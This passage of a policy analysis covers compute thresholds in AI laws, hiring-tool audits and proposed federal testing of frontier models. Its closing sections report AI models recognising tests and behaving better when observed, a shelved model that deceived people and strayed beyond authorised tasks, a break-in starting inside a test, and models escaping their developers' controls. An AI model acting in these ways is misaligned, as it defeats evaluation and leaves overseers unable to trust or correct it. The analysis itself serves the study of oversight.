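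The chatbot's maker may not control the updates either. In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it described as neither draft guidance nor a policy proposal. One of its questions is how device makers can detect and respond to updates to models they rent from other companies, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One possibility is a contract requiring the model company to keep the old version available for six months, so that the device maker could test the new one before switching.

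The FDA also suggested that model companies could voluntarily file technical information with it for device makers to refer to in their applications. This would help only if the companies took part and kept their files up to date.

Even a contract would not cover everything. HLTH (2026) reports that a chatbot's performance can change when its developers alter the instructions it receives, the documents it searches or its safety filters. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that American quality rules require new checks after a design change, but generative AI may drift without any distinct modification. The discussion paper suggests repeating tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of real answers. These methods don't depend on anyone noticing a change, so they would also suit Fibresolve and its ageing scans.

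### Why the FDA could correct its rule

Before the agency proposed a solution, it had accepted plans for future changes from makers of gene-sequencing tests. It was also asking AI companies to describe in their applications how they would modify their algorithms after sale, according to Hogan Lovells (2019), although it had not yet authorised a device that learned continuously during use. Covington dates the first AI change plans to 2020, two years before Congress gave such plans a firm legal basis in Section 515C.

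The central idea of approving a plan in advance was already in the 2019 paper, and public comment seems to have mostly refined it. The paper drew over a hundred responses from manufacturers, industry associations and others, which largely asked the FDA to clarify its expectations and follow emerging industry standards (JD Supra, 2019). The agency also held workshops and a meeting with patients, and it credits this feedback in its 2024 guidance.

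Industry demand is harder to separate from the FDA's own interests, because manufacturers wanted to release updates without waiting and the agency would have fewer updates to review. The FDA cited "strong interest" in change plans and a growing number of AI applications. New York's source-code bill, by contrast, would have burdened both the city and its vendors.

The FDA's experience best explains why its solution fitted the technology. The agency examines devices before they go on sale, so it could see how companies updated their models, while New York's task force had to rely on what city agencies volunteered. The change probably met so little resistance because industry and the regulator shared an interest in it. A duty to keep checking devices whose surroundings have changed would cost manufacturers money instead of saving it, and Congress did not make that duty a condition of having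 a plan.

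## Training compute as a measure of danger

A law that requires companies to check powerful models before release has to define which models count as powerful before anyone has checked them. Most legislators have therefore used *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They use it as a *proxy*, an easily measured substitute for what they want to know, which is whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack a power grid or cause some other disaster.

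### Why legislators count operations

A developer decides how large a model to build and how much text to train it on before renting the chips, so it knows the total compute in advance. Wang, Barocas and their two co-authors are mostly critical of technical proxies, but they accept that a compute threshold is easy to verify, applies to every developer in the same way and lets regulators act before a system can do damage.

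Compute was also a fairly good guide to ability. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced California's SB 1047, wrote in a statement printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the average performance of models rises predictably with compute, although performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models at the time were thought to have used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests on them had found "warning signs" but no hazardous abilities. Wiener wanted testing to start at 10^26 because nobody could rule out such abilities in the next generation.

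The usual estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. Training the four-weight loan model in one pass over 2,000 past borrowers, counting each borrower as a token, would therefore take about 6 × 4 × 2,000 = 48,000 operations. Even a model this small could refuse people loans unfairly, so compute is at best a guide to what a model can do and doesn't measure every kind of harm.

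Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion weights, so its training took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 used in American laws.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion weights would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the threshold. The EU presumes that Llama 3.1 405B poses a systemic risk but makes no such presumption about V3, even though V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, with less than a tenth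 of the training compute.

### What the number misses

DeepSeek's result is part of a trend. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 10^25 in just over two years at the slowest estimated rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. Legislators can't simply write a yearly reduction of the threshold into the law when the estimates differ this much.

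Developers can also let a model do more computation for each answer, by having it generate a long chain of reasoning or try a problem many times. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one try out of ten, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 30 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, with no change in training compute. Extra tries help much less when nobody can tell which answer is right. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses such methods. The paper presents this hundredfold reduction as a possibility, not a measurement.

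*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including the computation used to run a model in any measure of its performance. This makes sense for research but is hard to apply in legislation. Users decide how much computation to buy after the model's release, so the developer can't report the figure beforehand. A running total across all users would also rank a popular homework helper as more dangerous than an obscure model that someone runs for a month on a single weapons problem.

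A third gap is *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B generate a trillion tokens and trains a model with 8 billion weights on them. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so this step takes 8.1 × 10^23 operations, and training the small model takes another 4.8 × 10^22. Both count under the AI Act's recitals, but the total is still less than a tenth of the Act's 10^25 threshold, even though the small model learned from one that took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

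Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can take a model that someone else has published, fine-tune it for a dangerous task and report only a small number of operations.

### The thresholds compared

| Rule | Training compute | Added test |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | Over 10^26, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
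| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | Over 10^25 | None |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (June 2025) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million, or over $5 million for a model distilled from a covered one |

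*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how legal rules fail, quotes the executive order's compute limit for biological models, which is a thousand times lower than the order's general limit. The order's drafters evidently didn't think that danger depended on compute alone.

Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users, so it could add DeepSeek-V3 to the list. The American laws provide no way to cover a model below the threshold, except for the RAISE Act's clause on distillation. That clause would have missed the 8-billion-weight model in the example above because the model would have cost too little. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, the price implied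 by SB 1047's two figures, it would cost under $1 million, including the text it learned from.

Legislators added cost tests to spare small companies, but a fixed sum buys more compute every year. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the historical rate as a doubling of compute per dollar about every two years. At that rate, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations two years after legislators passed SB 1047. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, those operations would achieve what took 18 × 10^26 when the bill passed. Had the bill become law, a developer could then have trained a model that capable for just under $100 million without having to meet any of its requirements.

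A revenue test identifies companies that can afford the paperwork, but a well-funded start-up with no product yet could train a very capable model and avoid the heaviest duties. New York also moved to a revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

The rules also differ in how easily officials can correct them. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The executive order let the US Commerce Department redefine which models had to report. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its compute figures every year from 2027, but not its $100 million threshold. Under SB 53, a state department only recommends changes, and the legislature has to pass them.

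### How SB 1047 changed

SB 1047 would have required developers of "covered models" to write a safety plan before training and to test whether the finished model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Wiener amended the bill repeatedly between March and August 2024.

| Subject | Earlier version | As passed in August |
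|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, *or* similar performance | Over 10^26 operations *and* over $100 million |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | Over 25% of the original compute | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives | Only those the developer controls |
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
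| Fines for unsafe practices | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

The March version included the words "or similar performance" to account for improving algorithms. A model like DeepSeek-V3 would have been covered once it performed as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations. But staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks to use. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant, that any threshold would be obsolete within a year, and that small models can be riskier than large ones. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. In the statements the committee quoted, they defended safety rules for powerful AI but did not discuss how to measure how powerful a model is.

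By June, Wiener had replaced "or" with "and". The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this "The Big Flip". The change addressed the industry's complaint about uncertainty, but it worsened the problem of dangerous small models, because a model trained with little compute could no longer be covered however well it performed.

At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June, each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The committee's staff did more of the technical work in writing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) said that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day prove dangerous and that models trained with 10^26 "may end up being completely harmless". The committee's amendments therefore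 let the state update the compute figures.

The same amendments removed an exemption for developers who could show, before training, that their model would have no hazardous abilities. Staff were right that nobody can assess a model "before it exists". But a page after conceding that models above the threshold might be harmless, they wrote that the bill was based on the idea that such models are "inherently risky". They could instead have exempted developers who tested the finished model.

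The bill had to specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it. The committee's June version set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the compute needed for the bill to cover a model at all. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. Staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much further training. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, while its guide for customers indicated that a model's behaviour starts to change after about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, one 65-millionth as many.

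In August, Wiener added a second condition, based on cost, so that a person who spends less than $10 million fine-tuning a model has no duties under the bill. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this would protect open-source developers. The change also seems to have introduced a drafting error. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the original developer had to take precautions for any "derivative" of its model, a term defined to include copies that someone fine-tuned for *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the definition leaves out most copies fine-tuned for less, which are far more common.

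In April, the Senate committee described a "kill switch" that could stop every copy of a model on all computers. A company can do that with a chatbot on its own servers, but not with a model whose weights people have downloaded, so the duty assumed control that developers of open-weight models don't have. The Assembly committee limited the duty to models and copies the developer controls, and noted that the switch could be in the hardware instead of the model. For example, a cloud company could cut the power to the machines.

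Anthropic's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a July letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, asked California to stop prescribing safety measures and instead hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. It argued that, unlike a laptop maker, who can't prevent a terrorist from using the product, an AI developer can train a model to refuse. But it warned that safety methods were so new that state agencies might require the wrong ones. The bill would have applied to Anthropic, so the company had a commercial reason to want less enforcement before any harm occurred.

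Wiener accepted much of this. The final bill dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and the penalties for perjury, and it allowed fines for unsafe practices only after harm or an imminent threat. Fines were capped at 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a first fine could reach $10 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. Courts could still order a company to stop, but the bill no longer listed shutdown or deletion of a model as remedies.

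Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. It had asked that the agency be allowed only to raise the compute threshold, but under the final text the agency could also lower it. The bill also kept the requirement that cloud companies identify their customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

Calvin gave a technical reason for replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care": models can behave in unexpected ways, and nobody can foresee every harm. The AI Act's data rule changed in a similar way, from requiring error-free data to requiring an effort to make data error-free.

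The amendments did not win over the bill's opponents. The Senate passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May (LegiScan, *CA SB1047*) and the much weaker final text 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

### The governor's objection to size

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models. He added that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

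DeepSeek-V3 suggested three months later that Newsom was right about that. But this was a reason to add small models to the bill, not to leave out the large ones, and the veto left both without these duties.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Like the AI Act's intended purpose, these criteria concern how a system is used, and they suit a credit-scoring model. They would not identify a general chatbot that someone asks for help with a virus, because the danger comes from what the model can do for any user, whatever its intended purpose.

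In his veto message, Newsom called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and he convened an expert group, which reported in June 2025. That September he signed SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) presents as a follow-up to SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but mainly requires companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents. Since Newsom accepted the same measure of size a year later, the burden of SB 1047's duties probably influenced the veto more than his message suggests.

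### When a proxy parts from its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* offers a general theory of how such thresholds can fail, based on an idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win a boat race in a video game, but they rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Similarly, a law is *misspecified* when following its proxy, such as a compute threshold, no longer serves the law's purpose. The law may be overinclusive, covering harmless cases, or underinclusive, missing harmful ones.

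A legal threshold can be worth having even if it doesn't match the danger exactly. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but police can enforce it far more consistently than an order to "drive safely".

The article's closest precedent is the American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed, measured in millions of operations per second. It set the limit at 195 in 1991, and had to raise it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 85,000 by the end of 2000, because ordinary computers kept reaching it. By then people could also link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer prevented access to that much computing power. It remained in force until 2006.

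Officials knew which way to move the limit on supercomputers, but a threshold for training compute is harder to adjust. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips bring a growing number of ordinary models above it. A regulator who lowers the threshold to catch efficient dangerous models will also catch many harmless ones.

The article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often and updating it quickly. SB 1047 did fairly well by these standards. It directed the agency to set thresholds that would be exceeded by models that "pose significant risk", and to review those thresholds every year. Yearly reviews could still be too slow if algorithms improve at near the fastest estimated rate.

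Defenders of compute thresholds reply that thresholds are only a first filter, used to choose which models to examine for danger. Ansari takes this view, calling them useful for identifying models that may be highly capable but insufficient for governing what happens after training.

This reply is a good answer to overinclusiveness, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to run some tests. It is a poor answer to underinclusiveness, because the tests don't apply to a dangerous model below the threshold, so no later stage can correct the mistake. The reply therefore works better for the AI Act, which lets the Commission designate smaller models, than for SB 1047 or SB 53.

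Wang, Barocas and their co-authors would allow technical proxies only under three conditions: rules about uses and effects can't deal with the risk; the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself; and the benefits outweigh the harms. Catastrophic misuse of general models arguably meets the first two, since waiting for the harm would defeat the purpose of regulating. Whether a compute threshold meets the third depends on how many dangerous models it still covers, and that number shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

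### Misconception or approximation?

Lawmakers mostly knew that training compute was only an approximate measure of danger. Wiener acknowledged that it predicts performance on individual tasks less well, the executive order set a separate limit for biology, and legislators in both California and the EU provided for updates to their thresholds. The Assembly's staff, however, came close to confusing compute with danger when they removed the exemption.

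But the approximation relied on the assumption that nearly all of a model's ability comes from its own training run. That was a reasonable simplification in 2023, but it is now outdated. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act and California's legislature had passed SB 1047. Legislators could still have foreseen part of the problem, because distillation and better algorithms were already known by then.

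The original shutdown duty more likely reflects a misconception, because Meta and others were already publishing weights that they could not recall. The fine-tuning threshold also seems to have begun as one, but the legislature kept it, adding the $10 million condition, after legislative staff pointed out figures that undermined it, some of them from OpenAI's public guide. By August, legislators knew how little fine-tuning it takes to change a model and had decided that small developers should not be held responsible for such changes.

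## Audits and tests as proof of how a system will behave

A compute threshold only selects which models a company has to test, so it is no more useful than the tests. Laws that require testing before use also rest on the technical assumption that a system will keep behaving as it did when tested. Legislators first made this assumption about software with one narrow task, such as ranking job applicants.

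New York City's council turned to audits in 2021, four years after abandoning its source-code bill. Under Local Law 144, employers may use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

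As introduced in 2020, the bill defined the audit as a check of a tool's "predicted compliance" with employment discrimination laws. No auditor could have certified that, because compliance depends on what each employer does with the tool. The version that passed instead requires an audit of the tool's effect on people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, which an auditor can calculate.

### What an impact ratio measures

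Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants for warehouse jobs. (The figures are invented.)

| | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Able to do the job | Able and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 240 | 40% | 240 | 228 |
| Women | 400 | 144 | 36% | 160 | 80 |

The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women it is 36 / 40 = 0.90. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this result looks reassuring. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued under older laws could use that ratio as evidence.

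The last two columns, which the audit doesn't use, show that the tool passed 95% of the men who could do the job but only half of the women who could. The other 64 women it passed could not do the job. Employers rarely have these figures because they never find out how well rejected applicants would have worked. Without them, nobody can tell from the ratio whether a tool judges applicants correctly, since a program that tossed a coin for each applicant would get a ratio close to 1.0.

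Many tools score people instead of passing or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If the shares of men and women are equal, their ratio is 1.0, even if 19 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20.

The audit also leaves out age and disability, and the auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A company that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other companies' applicants, who may have applied for quite different jobs. Once the company has a year of its own records, the audit describes real decisions, so it is more useful as a record of those decisions than as a prediction of later ones.

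### How few employers published anything

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed it in the final rules of April 2023. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

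The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the tool's ranking 30% of the weight and an interview and a written test 35% each. It also does not cover a manager who formally considers everything but nearly always follows the ranking. The flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed a computer aid even when their instruments contradicted it, suggests that such managers are common. The rules depend on a technical assumption about how people use software, and that assumption was already doubtful when the department wrote them.

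Enforcement began in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and one that decides it isn't has nothing to publish. An outsider can't tell such an employer from one that is ignoring the law, which is what the paper's title refers to.

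The state comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received two complaints in two years and had found one problem among the 32 companies it checked. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls were misrouted. Even a helpline that worked would have received few such calls, because people who don't get an interview seldom learn that software rejected them.

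Local Law 144 provides little evidence about whether audits make hiring fairer, because its narrow scope and weak enforcement meant that few people saw an audit.

### Colorado's assessments

Colorado's AI law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was much broader. It covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance and health care. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used these systems also had to assess their impact every year and after any substantial modification. Each assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data, known limitations, performance and monitoring.

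This approach came closer than New York's law to testing whether a system works. But it set no standard measurement, so two companies could assess the same tool in ways that nobody could compare. Its drafters accepted the lack of a standard because a lender and a hospital need different tests.

No company ever had to do one of these assessments. When Polis signed the law, he asked legislators to improve it. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the spring of 2025, and in a special session that August they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but keeps duties toward individuals, such as telling people about an automated decision, explaining an unfavourable one and letting them ask for human review.

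The change doesn't show that Colorado's legislators had lost faith in testing, because businesses had complained mainly about cost and liability, and the legislature had no failed assessments to learn from. But the state dropped its only requirement to examine results for groups of people, which individual explanations can't reveal. In the table above, each rejected woman could receive a true explanation without anyone noticing that the tool had rejected half of the able women.

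### Three properties that general models lack

Hiring tools and credit models at least permit a meaningful test. Wang and Barocas, with Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, attribute this to three properties of the test. It has a clear target, because developers trained the system for a known task. Its scope is bounded, because the evaluator knows what inputs the system will receive. It is also reproducible, so another evaluator using the same inputs and measure gets the same result.

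All three properties weaken when a recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot. Its developer trained it to predict text, so it has no built-in definition of a good ranking. Evaluators usually test general abilities such as reasoning instead, using sets of custom-written questions, often multiple choice. The paper calls the link between those scores and real tasks "often quite tenuous". A model that answers 95% of logic questions correctly may still rank warehouse workers badly.

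Recruiters can give the chatbot any instructions they like, so its range of uses is open-ended. One recruiter might ask for "the best ten" and another for "people who will fit in with a young team", and a test of the first instruction is poor evidence about the second. Results are also hard to reproduce, because they change with the wording of the instruction and because the chatbot draws its words at random. On one run the impact ratio for women might be 0.90, and on the next, with the same 1,000 CVs, 0.78. The auditor could average many runs, but the average would not show how the single run that screens an applicant will turn out.

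Fine-tuning adds another difficulty, since the company that adapts a model may change the behaviour that the original developer tested. The paper uses the term "framing trap" for testing a model apart from the people and institutions that will use it, and argues that this trap is largely unavoidable for general-purpose models. It cites SB 1047 as an example, a bill that would have relied on such tests to find out whether a model could cause critical harm.

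The argument is very strong for discrimination, which depends on who applies and what the employer does with the ranking. It is weaker for the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed. If evaluators get a model to write working instructions for a biological weapon, they have learned something important about that model, regardless of who uses it. A failed attempt proves less, because a more skilful user might succeed.

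### What the federal proposals require

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for testing the most advanced models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
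|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Decisive moment | Ongoing assessment, in the July version | Before release | Before internal or external deployment |
| Standard | No binding federal safety standard | What the regulator requires for approval | Safety standards set by the government |

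The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, relies most on testing to predict how a model will behave. It would create a licensing system, so the evidence available at approval has to justify everything users later do with the model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Maloy, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, expressed a similar idea more modestly, saying in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Showing that someone has looked for problems is much easier than showing that there are none. The draft goes further than Maloy's remark, because it would require models to meet the government's standards, and the Commerce Secretary could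 block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft by Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte. A supporter of that draft called its evaluations "an independent crash test of the products themselves" in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. General-purpose models don't meet the two conditions that make crash tests work for cars. Most serious collisions resemble a few standard ones, and a car doesn't acquire new ways of crashing when its owner gives it different instructions.

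The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, moved away from the crash test. Under the bill, a verifier would assess a company's written safety framework, its management, how it monitors risks and what it does about those it finds. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. Developers with at least $1 billion in spending would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time of deployment.

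The verifier must still decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is hard because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of one. A verifier who puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000 gets an expected loss of $10 million a year, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 gets $1 billion. If the model is worth $200 million a year to its users, the two verifiers would reach opposite conclusions, even if they had read the same test results.

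The July text also has an unusual safeguard against outdated assumptions. An organisation applying for a licence must explain how its methods will keep up with changes in the technology, and it loses the licence if they become obsolete. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for not writing one testing method into law. This flexibility is an advantage over New York's impact ratio, which the city can't replace without changing its rules. But the safeguard depends on somebody noticing that a method has stopped working, and the clearest sign would be a serious failure in a model that had passed.

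A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to look carefully for problems, but also to list every conceivable weakness, and a report with that many warnings may not help a regulator.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte did not formally sponsor the revision, which no longer overrides stronger state laws.

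### Failing a test and passing one

Rare failures are hard to find by testing, even when the test perfectly resembles real use. Suppose an AI agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000. If evaluators give it 3,000 tasks, the chance that they see no failure is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. The agent will probably pass, and customers who then give it a million tasks will see about 100 failures. To have a 95% chance of catching the fault, evaluators would need to run about 30,000 tasks and check every one.

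That calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in actual use. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't correct the error, because it isn't due to chance.

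Tests still change what companies do. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

These two facts are compatible because a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. A model that deceives its evaluators has shown that it can and sometimes does deceive people. If it also tends to behave better under observation, its behaviour in use is likely to be worse than the test suggested. A good result may mean that the model is safe, or that the evaluators tried the wrong tasks, ran too few of them, or revealed that it was a test.

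Bad test results can also mislead. A model may attack a computer because the test looks like a game in which attacking is the goal, and then never do so when customers use it. Evaluators can check this by making the test more realistic or changing the instructions. The two kinds of error also have different consequences, since a false alarm delays a product while a missed danger reaches the public.

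Since test results are often inconclusive, it matters who has the burden of proof. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, a developer without convincing evidence can't release its model. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an inconclusive test would leave the model on the market, because the Commerce Secretary could suspend it only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk and would have to justify the order if the developer demanded a hearing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only by making a fresh finding.

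### Who should do the testing

Verification organisations need staff who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that build them, but few such people exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a critique of a blueprint for federal rules, points out that the blueprint assumes a private industry of assessors that would have to be built from nothing. The critique argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

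This is plausible. If five companies each released six models a year and a team needed four weeks to test each one, the work would take 120 team-weeks a year, enough to occupy two or three teams. But the SAFE AI Act also covers models that companies use only internally, and developers produce many more of those. The institute also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the agency responsible, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

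People also disagree about what makes an evaluator independent. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, although AI companies would hire them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. People who worry about those risks are more likely than others to have learned how to test for them, so excluding them would shrink an already small profession.

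Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Legislators, meanwhile, "are still learning about the job — and its pitfalls", according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### Approval, monitoring and evaluators inside companies

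A single approval before release suits dangers that people can't undo. If a published model can help someone make a biological weapon, nobody learns anything useful by watching what happens next. But a single approval works badly for frequent, smaller harms. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks will probably pass its test, then fail about 100 times in a million tasks. If monitoring catches even one in ten of those failures, the developer will have about ten cases to study. By then, the people affected by the other failures, and usually by those ten as well, will already have been harmed.

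Approval before release also comes too late for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups asked the Senate to require independent evaluations before models are deployed "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). Even that requirement wouldn't have covered the break-in, which began inside a test. Preventing such an attack depends on how well the developer isolates the test, and an evaluator can inspect that isolation beforehand without predicting what the model will do.

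Regulators can learn from incident reports about failures that nobody thought to test for, if the law defines incidents broadly enough. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compared the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act with state laws, noted that the draft did not count a model's deception of its own developer as an incident. The July text counts such deception if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls and it shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The text sensibly excludes deception in evaluations designed to provoke it, since otherwise the companies that tested most thoroughly would have the most incidents to report.

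A developer can report only what it notices, and successful deception by a model is by definition hard to notice. The developer also has reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did when it failed to report under the EU's rules that its models had escaped in May. Reports are therefore more reliable when someone else can look at the same records.

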